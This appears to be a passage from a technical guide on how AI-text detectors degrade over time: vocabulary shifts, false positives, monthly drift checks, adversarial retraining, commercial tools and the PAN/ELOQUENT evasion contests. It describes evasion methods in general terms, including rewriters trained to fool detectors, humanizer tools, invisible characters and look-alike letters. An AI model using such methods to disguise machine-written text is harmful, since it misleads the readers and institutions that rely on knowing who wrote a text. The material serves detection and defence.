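Geng and Trotta argue that publicity caused the decline. Studies published in March and April 2024 had singled out words of this kind as typical of ChatGPT, and the fall began almost at once. Another group blamed the release of GPT-4o, but that model didn't come out until May. Use of "significant", which a less widely cited paper had named, kept rising, though it is also a common word that would make few readers suspicious.

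The timing counts against GPT-4o as the trigger, but it doesn't rule out changes to the models, since companies also adjust them between named releases. The newer figures only partly fit the publicity explanation. One of the well-known 2024 papers had named both "intricate" and "pivotal", yet in 2025 "intricate" fell and "pivotal" held steady. Yearly figures also show timing only roughly, because articles appear months after their authors write them.

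Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, checked whether words ordinarily rise and fall in use like this. They sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts for each month from 2013 to 2025 and divided the years into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window they picked the 100 words whose frequency had changed most. Style words that rose and then fell were far more common in the 2022–2025 window than in any earlier one, so ordinary fashion is a poor explanation. They acknowledge, however, that newer models using the words less could have contributed, and their data don't establish the cause.

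A falling count also doesn't show that people use AI less. Jagadeesan and colleagues also built a mathematical model of writers who decide how much work to give an AI and how much to edit the result, and who are penalised if a detector flags it. In this model, introducing a detector never increases the feature it looks for, but it can lead some writers to use AI more. If the detector would flag even their own prose, they have to clean up whatever they submit, so the AI's quirks are less of a reason to avoid it.

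To check whether the models have changed, an operator can give each new model the same requests and count the word in its output, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did for "rather than". Counts from published papers reflect both how often the models use the word and how their users edit the text.

### After Wikipedia published its list

Wikipedia editors who look for AI text maintain a public guide to its signs. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the guide's warning that some text with these signs is written by humans, because models learned from human writing, including that of Wikipedia's editors. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide recommends looking for several signs together.

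In January 2026 an entrepreneur turned 24 patterns from Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing into an add-on that instructs a chatbot to avoid them. beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* quotes a report that more than 1,600 people starred the add-on on the code-sharing site GitHub within days. According to *This plugin uses Wikipedia’s AI-spotting guide*, the developer planned to update it whenever the guide changed, so each improvement the editors made would also improve the add-on. The guide cautions that just removing the signs could make detection harder, and asks editors to fix the underlying problems in the text.

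The add-on's popularity doesn't show how often its output gets past an editor, and the signs are still widespread. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on the web as in 2023, and that Oxford commas were up by 62%. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that "delve" and "pivotal" also keep turning up. Many people evidently still publish AI text without removing these signs, and the list can help to identify it. But the absence of the listed signs is now weaker evidence that a person wrote the text.

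Some writers change their prose for fear of a false flag. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who uses AI and worries about having started to think like a chatbot. Kirshner runs each piece through Pangram before publication and has had to "rewrite sentences of my own work" to pass. Flags matter to authors because publishers use Pangram to vet manuscripts. In 2026 it flagged two prize-winning stories, one of them by a writer who denies using AI.

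When writers revise their texts until a detector passes them, its false positive rate becomes harder to measure. Nearly all of those texts will pass, so an estimate based on them will be too low for writers who don't check their work with the detector.

### High scores on cues that disappear

A detector can also fail on new material when nobody has adapted to it, because it learned cues that have little to do with authorship. Pudasaini and colleagues investigated this in March 2026 with a classifier that had placed seventh in a public competition with an F1 score of about 0.80. Its most influential cue was the number of paragraphs. The median was one paragraph for the AI texts it caught and 17 for the human texts it correctly passed, but the human texts it wrongly flagged also had a median of one. Paragraph breaks are formatting that can be lost when someone pastes an essay into a web form.

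The classifier with that F1 score flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written texts in the 10,000-text test, a false positive rate of 74%. Because AI texts made up 63% of the test, flagging every text would have given an F1 score of 0.77.

The same researchers tried two classifiers on models released after the training data. One missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The other, which counts paragraphs, missed only 3% of GPT-5.2's texts but 18% of Gemini's. An operator who tested either classifier on a single new model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other models. The paragraph-counting classifier also flags many human texts, which makes its 3% miss rate less impressive.

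In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (July 2026), Shen, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of topic. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on nine of the ten topics in the MAGE collection and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each topic in turn. The same models wrote the AI texts throughout. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 80% of AI texts when it had seen all the topics in training, but an average of 59% on unseen topics, ranging from 27% to 87%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93.

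Moving to a different collection could reduce detection much more. Detection rates ranged from 3% to 89%, depending on the pair of collections. One classifier caught 4% of the AI texts in the new collection, even though its AUROC there was 0.92.

These detection rates hold only if someone resets the threshold for the new material. Without that step, most of the harm would have fallen on human writers. The classifier gave 60% of 5,000 human texts on unseen topics a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Its confident verdicts on human and AI texts combined were right 69% of the time. Almost all the confident mistakes were on human texts, so an operator who monitored only AI texts would not have noticed the problem.

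Shen and colleagues varied the topic, not the date, but a school makes the same kind of change whenever it sets a new type of assignment.

### A monthly check

To notice drift before it affects many decisions, an operator can follow a routine:

1. Keep a fixed set of human and AI texts and score it every month. The texts never change, so any movement in their scores means that the detector has changed, perhaps through a vendor's update.
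2. Add new AI texts each month, written to the same requests by the models people currently use. Add every major new model as soon as it comes out, and include faithful rewrites made with current tools.
3. Collect recent human writing of known origin, and keep it separate from writing that predates ChatGPT.
4. Plot the scores of human and AI texts apart, with one line for each model and the threshold marked.
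5. Run all the checks on the same texts, and record how often they disagree on real submissions.

The third step is the most difficult. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), about half of new articles, blog posts and listicles online are primarily AI-generated, so an operator can't gather recent web pages and assume people wrote them. Supervised writing, such as an essay from an exam room without internet access, is much safer, although it differs from homework.

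A little contamination does a lot of harm. Suppose that 5% of a supposedly human set is AI text, and that the detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The measured false positive rate is then

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 5.5%

and an operator might abandon a detector that was working properly. Writing from before ChatGPT avoids this problem but can't show how people write now. If the recent set starts to draw more flags than the old one, either people's writing has changed or AI text has got into the set, and the operator should check where the flagged texts came from.

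The plot also helps show how serious a change is. If the human and AI scores shift in the same direction by the same amount, the signal still separates them and a new threshold may be enough. If they move towards each other, the signal is weakening, and the operator may have to retrain or replace the detector.

### How many texts to test

Small samples vary by chance, so the operator needs enough texts to tell drift from luck. If a detector catches a share p of AI texts, the standard error of that share in a sample of n texts is

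√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a detector that has been catching 90%, the table shows how clearly a fall to 80% would stand out.

| Known AI texts | Standard error | Size of the fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 1.5 |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 2.4 |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 4.7 |

A fall from 90% to 80% could easily be bad luck in a sample of 20 texts, but almost certainly isn't in a sample of 200, provided the operator knows the earlier rate accurately. If the 90% also comes from a sample of 200, the fall is only about 2.8 standard errors.

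Checking every month creates more opportunities for false alarms. If the operator investigates whenever the rate drops two standard errors below 90%, chance alone will cause a false alarm in roughly one year out of four. Waiting for a drop of three standard errors reduces this to about one year in thirty. Under that stricter rule, the operator would still detect a real fall to 80% in the first month about nine times out of ten with 200 texts, but only about one time in eleven with 20.

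Each major model needs its own sample. Suppose the 200 texts come from ten models in equal numbers, and the detector's rate on one of them drops from 90% to 50%. The overall rate falls only to 86%, a drop of less than two standard errors, so the operator would probably miss a serious failure on what may be the most popular model.

Human samples have to be larger to show a change in the false positive rate. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of flags among 200 human texts rises from two to four, a difference that could be chance. Among 1,000 texts it rises from 10 to 20, a change of about three standard errors.

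Average scores can reveal drift sooner than counts of flags. If the scores of AI texts follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, a fall in the share flagged from 90% to 80% means their average has moved by 0.44 standard deviations. That is about six standard errors with 200 texts and two with 20. But averaging is little better than counting flags for a detector like the one Shen and colleagues tested, which gave 99.4% of texts a probability within 0.05 of either zero or one.

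### When checks stop agreeing

Disagreement between checks on real submissions can sometimes reveal an evasion tool that the operator has never heard of, which texts of known origin can't do. In the earlier example, 5% of 10,000 texts are AI-written, and two independent checks, A and B, each catch 90% of AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. The table gives the expected number of flags before and after two kinds of drift.

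| Situation | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 139 | 139 | 406 |
| Evasion cuts A's detection rate to 2% | 95 | 535 | 10 |
| B starts to flag 5% of human texts | 135 | 515 | 410 |

In both cases, the number of texts that only B flags almost quadruples. The operator can tell the cases apart by counting the texts that both checks flag. That number falls sharply if A has stopped catching AI text, but hardly changes if B has started to flag more human writing. The changes would be smaller in practice, because real checks have correlated errors and AI users would seldom all start evading detection at once. An operator should record the normal counts for each type of assignment, since a switch from essays to lab reports could also change them.

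When two checks disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. Geng and Trotta found that the average Binoculars score of arXiv abstracts stayed level over the years in which words typical of ChatGPT surged. But the score also changed little when they had GPT-4o-mini revise the abstracts, so the level average doesn't rule out widespread AI revision of this kind.

Two checks can also keep agreeing because the same rewriting tool defeats both. The number of submissions flagged by both then falls, without a rise in the number flagged by only one. The same pattern could equally mean that fewer people are using AI. To find out which explanation is right, the operator can use different evidence, such as editing histories, to examine a random sample of submissions, including some that neither check flagged.

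## Retraining and replacing signals

When a regular check shows that a signal has weakened, the operator's best response depends on what has changed.

| Response | Drift it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Scores have shifted but still separate human from AI text | Recent human texts of known origin, and more false positives if the overlap has grown |
| Retrain on new and rewritten text | New models, and rewriting tools the operator knows about | Labelled texts, new tests, and sometimes lower accuracy on other material |
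| Measure something else | Models have dropped a habit, or people have picked it up | Finding a new signal and testing whether it fails together with the old ones |
| Limit access to scores | Evaders optimise against the detector | Honest writers and outside testers lose access too |
| Change a watermark key | Someone has worked out the pattern | The provider has to test texts with the old keys as well |

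Most of these changes put the detector's earlier error rates out of date, so the operator has to measure them again before relying on its flags.

### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold is the easiest response, because the detector itself stays the same. It works when AI texts still score higher than human ones but the old threshold no longer falls between the two groups. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reports that a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.989 on the test texts of a detection contest, but an accuracy of only about 80% at the contest's fixed threshold of 0.5. The other reported scores imply that it missed about 27% of the AI texts and flagged almost no human ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of the missed texts while flagging few more human ones.

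Thorat also used about 26,000 texts from other collections to adjust a second classifier's scores so that they would match real probabilities. The classifier's average contest score rose from 0.960 to 0.974 on the main test but fell from 0.920 to 0.911 on texts that other teams had written to evade detection. The adjustment helped on only six of twelve further collections, so an operator should set a new threshold using texts like those the detector will be used on.

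Changing the threshold cannot fix a signal that no longer separates AI text from human text. As in the earlier example of a writer choosing among ten drafts, lowering the threshold far enough to catch the AI text also flags many more human texts.

### A rewriter and a detector that train against each other

If a new model writes differently from older ones, the operator can add its output to the training data. If people are evading the detector, the training data also need rewritten AI text, labelled as AI. Adversarial training produces these rewrites automatically, by training a rewriting program and a detector in turn against each other. In 2023 Hu, Chen and Ho, in *RADAR*, described what they believed was the first AI-text detector made this way. Training has four steps:

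1. A language model continues the openings of human web documents, which gives an AI text to pair with each human one.
2. The rewriter paraphrases the AI texts, the detector scores the results, and training pushes the rewriter towards wording that the detector takes for human.
3. The detector trains on the human texts, the original AI texts and the rewritten ones.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the detector's AUROC on separate texts stops improving.

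Let D(x) be the detector's estimate of the probability that a person wrote text x. In the third step, the detector adjusts itself to reduce the average of

−log D(human) + λ × [ −log(1 − D(AI)) − log(1 − D(rewritten AI)) ]

Each human text comes with two AI texts, so λ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the AI texts to stop them from dominating the total. A human text that the detector gives a D of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the total. A rewritten AI text with the same D adds 2.30 before weighting, so the detector learns most from the rewrites that fool it.

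Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on text reworded by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training. RADAR's AUROC was 31.64% higher than that of the best of six other detectors. On AI text that had not been reworded, it performed about as well as the others.

RADAR has performed poorly in later tests. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested it on three sets of texts with a fixed threshold and found a balanced accuracy of 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts passed. On the RAID benchmark, with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, RADAR caught 64% of AI texts. Wang and colleagues had also trained a rewriter that got 95% of its texts past RADAR.

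A likely reason is that RADAR was trained against only one rewriter, on text from models with at most seven billion parameters. A detector trained this way learns to catch the rewrites that one rewriter produces, but a later rewriter may produce different ones.

### Robustness that came from cleaning the text

Mady and colleagues trained a detector, DeBERTa-ConPara, on about 1.5 million texts, including many altered ones from RAID. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 96.6% of the AI texts in RAID's hidden test, whose labels the researchers never saw. They then investigated what made the detector robust.

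They separately varied whether they cleaned the training texts, for example by removing invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters with the originals, and whether they cleaned each text before scoring it. The table gives the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Training texts | Texts to be scored | All AI texts | With look-alike letters | With invisible characters |
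|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 79.5% | 11% | 1% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 93.8% | 86% | 74% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97% | 97% |

Cleaning the training texts harmed the detector because RAID contains many altered versions of the same documents. Cleaning made some of these versions identical to the originals, and the usual removal of duplicates then deleted about 35% of the RAID texts, so the detector could not learn from those alterations.

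Two of RAID's twelve classes of attack account for almost all of the difference between the rows. In the other ten, the gap between altered and unaltered text was about the same however the researchers had prepared the texts. Paraphrase remained a weakness, with detection ranging from 76% to 90% across the versions they built. Mady and colleagues saw the same pattern in Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector. An operator can therefore get much of this protection without retraining, by cleaning texts before scoring them, as Shill and Nandi's results also suggested.

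Training on more altered text helped little. When the researchers used all of RAID's training data, about six times as much, detection on the hidden test rose by half a point, far less than the spread of almost 11 points between three training runs of a single version. On MAGE, another collection, detection fell from 92.0% to 88.6%. Other detectors show a sharper trade-off between performance on RAID and on other collections. One caught 96% of RAID's AI texts at a 5% false positive rate, but its balanced accuracy on the other collections averaged only 55%.

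### Whether hardening harms edited human text

Hardening a detector against rewritten text could lead it to flag human writing that has been through an editor or a translation program. In RADAR's training, every rewritten text carries the label "AI", so the detector may learn to treat signs of rewriting as signs of AI authorship.

Shill and Nandi's results fit this explanation, since RADAR flagged 37% of human texts that they had translated into another language and back. But the results don't prove it, because Fast-DetectGPT had no such training and still flagged 20% of human texts after a machine paraphrase.

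A proper test would compare the same detector before and after hardening on edited human texts, each time setting the threshold to flag 1% of unedited human texts. The published results for these detectors don't settle the question. Hu and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, and RAID's rules fix the overall false positive rate in advance. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, retrained a detector on evasive texts and found that it flagged at most 4% of human texts that were not in its training data. A 4% rate is already high for a school, and they did not test edited human writing separately.

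For this comparison, 1,000 edited human texts are enough to reveal a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. If hardening raises the rate, the operator can add edited human texts to the training data with the label "human". This should help wherever editing leaves some difference between human and AI text.

### GPTZero, Turnitin and Pangram

The best-known commercial detectors have all changed since 2023. Edward Tian, then a student at Princeton, released GPTZero in January of that year. It used perplexity and burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies between sentences. Human writing was expected to vary more than model writing. For example, if one text has three equally long sentences with an average surprise of 1.0 each, and another has three of the same length with 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, the two texts have the same perplexity but only the second is bursty.

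Both measures are easy to calculate and to optimise against. GPTZero has since moved to a trained classifier, which seems to rely on something more specific than unpredictability. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, it responded mainly to traces of the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Turnitin, which many universities already used to find plagiarism, added AI detection in April 2023. It later began to mark passages that a paraphrasing program seemed to have reworded, and in 2025 it added detection of "humanizer" tools. These additions target evasion by tools the company has studied. But a student who runs an essay they wrote themselves through such a tool may leave the same traces in it. A university that uses these features needs to know how often they flag such essays.

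Pangram made retraining part of its method early on. In its 2024 technical report, Emi and Spero describe how the developers run the detector on a large body of human writing and collect the texts it wrongly flags as AI-generated. They then have models write counterparts on the same subjects and retrain the detector on both. Because the added human texts are ones the detector misclassified, this should reduce false positives in particular.

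Thorat points out that retraining on hard cases can't distinguish difficult texts from corrupted ones. Thorat's system therefore had five small classifiers vote on every training text. It kept a text only if at least three voted for it and no more than one rejected it as a confident mistake. This removed 12% to 17% of the texts in each collection.

According to Pangram's *AI Detector*, the company tests every release broadly and tests again whenever a major new model appears. In July 2026 it reported catching 99.8% of texts by Claude Opus 5 and 99.6% of those by GPT-5.6. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure false positives.

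Independent tests with rewriting tools had more mixed results. Pangram 4 still caught most texts from the tool in the *IdeaLens* test, but the tool Karr and colleagues used got nearly all AI abstracts past both Pangram and GPTZero. A detection company can collect text from a new model the day it is released, but it can train on a rewriting tool's output only after learning that the tool exists. Retraining is therefore likely to keep up with new models better than with new ways to evade detection.

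### Measuring something else

If models drop a habit, the operator can look for a signal that depends less on any one model. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a narrow signal that disappeared between the training and test data. The task was to distinguish human-written solutions to problems from AI-written ones. All the training examples were mathematical, but 84% of the test examples came from other subjects, such as business and finance. One model's habit of announcing a "Final Answer" appeared in 94% of the training examples Condrey checked for it, but in none of the test examples.

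Condrey argues that general measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once, are more robust because they can be calculated for any text. The results support this only weakly, since a measure that can be calculated in every subject may not separate human from AI writing in every subject. Adding seven such measures raised a classifier's F1 score by 0.172 on texts like the training data, but by only 0.009 on the real test.

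A new signal can also make a detector worse. Mady and colleagues added 30 measures of style, readability and vocabulary to their classifier, and detection at a 1% false positive rate fell in all four versions they compared on RAID. In one version, the detection rate for AI poems dropped from 88% to 38%, while the rate for most other kinds of writing changed by a few points at most. An operator who looked only at the average could have missed this, so new signals need separate tests on each kind of text.

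### The PAN and ELOQUENT contests

Most tests of a retrained detector use evasion methods that its developers already know. Two research groups, PAN and ELOQUENT, avoid this by running paired contests. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* explains that one set of teams builds detectors while another looks for new ways to avoid detection without seeing the detectors. PAN's organisers also had models imitate particular human authors and said the test would include surprises, such as new models or unfamiliar alterations.

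PAN ranks detectors by the average of five measures: AUROC, F1, accuracy with an allowance for undecided cases, how close the scores are to the true labels, and a version of F1 that penalises false flags more heavily. The table shows part of the official leaderboard, as Thorat reproduces it.

| Rank | Detector | Average of five measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suspiciously-coherent | 0.975 | 0.989 |
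| 2 | DACTYL (Thorat) | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| 3 | plagiarism-detector-com | 0.968 | 0.997 |
| Unranked | mdok, the 2025 winner | 0.968 | 0.995 |
| 4 | dsgt-pan-26 | 0.921 | 0.981 |
| 7 | writerslogic-inc (Condrey) | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| Unranked | Baseline with no knowledge of the texts | 0.728 | 0.500 |

A detector that can't distinguish AI text from human text can score 0.728, so the leaderboard makes weak detectors look better than they are. That detector's scores match what a program would get by labelling every text as AI-written, if about three-quarters of the test texts were AI-written. The third-placed team had the highest AUROC and lost points mainly because the scores it gave texts were less well placed around the threshold.

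The most useful result for an operator is mdok's. The organisers entered it again as a baseline a year after it won, and only two teams beat it. Ordinary drift had therefore not made a good detector useless within a year, at least on the kinds of text the contest had used before. Condrey's detector had a larger gap between years, scoring 0.979 on the 2025 test and 0.891 on the 2026 test.

ELOQUENT runs the other half, in which teams try to get a classifier to label their text as human-written. Lower scores rank higher. According to the leaderboard that Galat and Rizoiu reproduce, their University of Technology Sydney team took the first five places, with scores from 0.144 to 0.308. Tommasel and Rodriguez came sixth and seventh with 0.320 and 0.338, and the tenth entry scored 0.926.

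Good detectors still did fairly well on the evasive texts overall. Thorat's three detectors averaged between 0.877 and 0.920. But those averages cover all the entries, so they don't show how the detectors did against the best entries.

Galat and Rizoiu also tested directly how long retraining stays effective. An evasion method that had won in 2025 got between 57% and 99% of texts past a classifier trained on that year's contest data, depending on which model wrote the text. They then trained a larger classifier on evasive texts of this kind, and no more than 2.5% of the method's texts got past it.

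They then tried new kinds of evasion that the retraining had not covered. The most successful got 80% of its texts past a retrained detector. The researchers added about 1,000 human passages in a similar style to the training data, expecting the figure to fall to 20% or less, but it rose to 85%. With only human examples of the style, the detector apparently learned to classify it as human but not to recognise a model's imitation of it.

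Retraining also changed which evasion methods worked against the detector. In one comparison, the methods that worked best against the retrained detector mostly failed against three detectors trained only on the 2025 contest data, and vice versa. This is a reason to keep an old detector running alongside its replacement for a while, with thresholds that hold their combined false positive rate at the chosen limit. Running both is not a complete defence, because one other method, the main component of the winning entry, got 65% of its texts past the retrained detector and at least 97% past each of the others.

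### Limiting access and changing keys

The contests also show how much protection a detector gets when evaders can't see its scores. Tommasel and Rodriguez had no access to the competing detectors, so they trained their model against a smaller imitation of mdok. It got 98.5% of its texts past the imitation but ranked only sixth in the contest. They conclude that the evasion only partly transferred. The contest score isn't a pass rate, so the size of the loss is unclear. The Sydney team also had no access to the competing detectors, and its winning score was less than half of Tommasel and Rodriguez's.

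Limiting the number of checks can help against people who test several drafts and pick one by its score, because they can test fewer drafts. The limit fails if people can open more accounts or use a similar detector elsewhere. It also doesn't help with new models or changes in human writing. An operator who restricts access should exempt independent testers, who need to run many checks to measure the detector's errors.

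Changing a watermark key helps against someone who has learned part of the pattern, perhaps by studying many marked texts, and can remove or forge the watermark. It does not help against ordinary paraphrasing, which replaces the marked words whatever the key is.

Old texts keep their old pattern, so the provider has to keep every key and test each text against all of them. Suppose it changes the key monthly and tests a text against a year's keys. If each test has a 1% false positive rate and the tests err independently, the combined rate is

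1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

To bring this back to 1%, each test may flag only about 0.08% of human texts. In the simplified watermark described earlier, this stricter threshold would lower detection from 89% to 64% for 200-word texts, and from 99.7% to 97% for 400-word texts. Knowing when someone wrote a text reduces the loss, because the provider can skip the keys it was not yet using.

### How good any text detector can be

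Even a perfectly retrained detector can't separate texts that people and models are equally likely to write. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as an upper limit on AUROC that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text.

To define TV, take any collection of possible texts. Find the probability that an AI text belongs to it, and subtract the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference that any collection can give. It is 0 if people and models produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so

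true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The best conceivable detector would reach this limit at every threshold, until its true positive rate was 100%. The area under its curve gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector could catch more than 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder as models write more like humans, and that paraphrasing can reduce TV further.

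The formula doesn't give the size of TV, but test results can set a lower bound on it. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* reports a miss rate of 1.8% and a false positive rate of 0.6% for mdok in the contest it won. Its true positive rate was therefore 97.6 points above its false positive rate, which suggests a TV of about 0.98 or more for that kind of text. A poor result proves much less, because the texts may be nearly indistinguishable or the detector may only be measuring the wrong thing.

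Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small distance between the distributions of human and AI text can grow if the detector sees more text from the same source. Hu and colleagues summarise the result as saying that reliable detection is possible unless the two distributions are identical.

For example, suppose a habit appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for one text is 0.2. An operator with many independent texts from one source can tell more reliably whether the source is AI or human by counting how many contain the habit. The last column is for a 1% false positive rate.

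| Texts from one source | TV | Limit on AUROC | AI sources caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 96% |

With only one text, the operator catches far less than the theoretical 21%, because 40% of human texts have the habit too and a strict rule can flag only a few of the texts that contain it.

The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit matters most for a single short text, such as a product review or a job applicant's paragraph, and for text that someone has optimised to resemble human writing. The reply matters when a platform judges an account with hundreds of posts, or when a document is very long. Even then, the texts must provide fairly independent evidence, and the operator must know which differences to look for. Sentences in one essay share a topic and a style, so each adds less evidence than a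 separate text would. Longer texts may also do little to help against optimisation. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model to evade a detector, doubling the length of the texts did little to help that detector.

Collecting more text from one person can also strengthen a false accusation. The calculation assumes that an honest source uses the habit in 40% of its texts, but that is an average over many people. If one honest writer uses it in 60% of their work, the test cannot distinguish 100 of their texts from an AI source's, and the operator will flag that writer 96% of the time. More samples reduce chance variation, but they don't remove a lasting difference between one writer and the average.

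The same limit applies to edited writing. Suppose one tool rewrites both human and AI essays, and the total variation distance between the two rewritten groups is 0.5. A detector that catches 90% of the rewritten AI essays must flag at least 40% of the rewritten human ones. Retraining can't lower that figure, because the rewritten text doesn't contain enough information to separate the two groups any better. To flag fewer human essays, the operator would have to accept a lower detection rate or use evidence from outside the text, such as an editing history.
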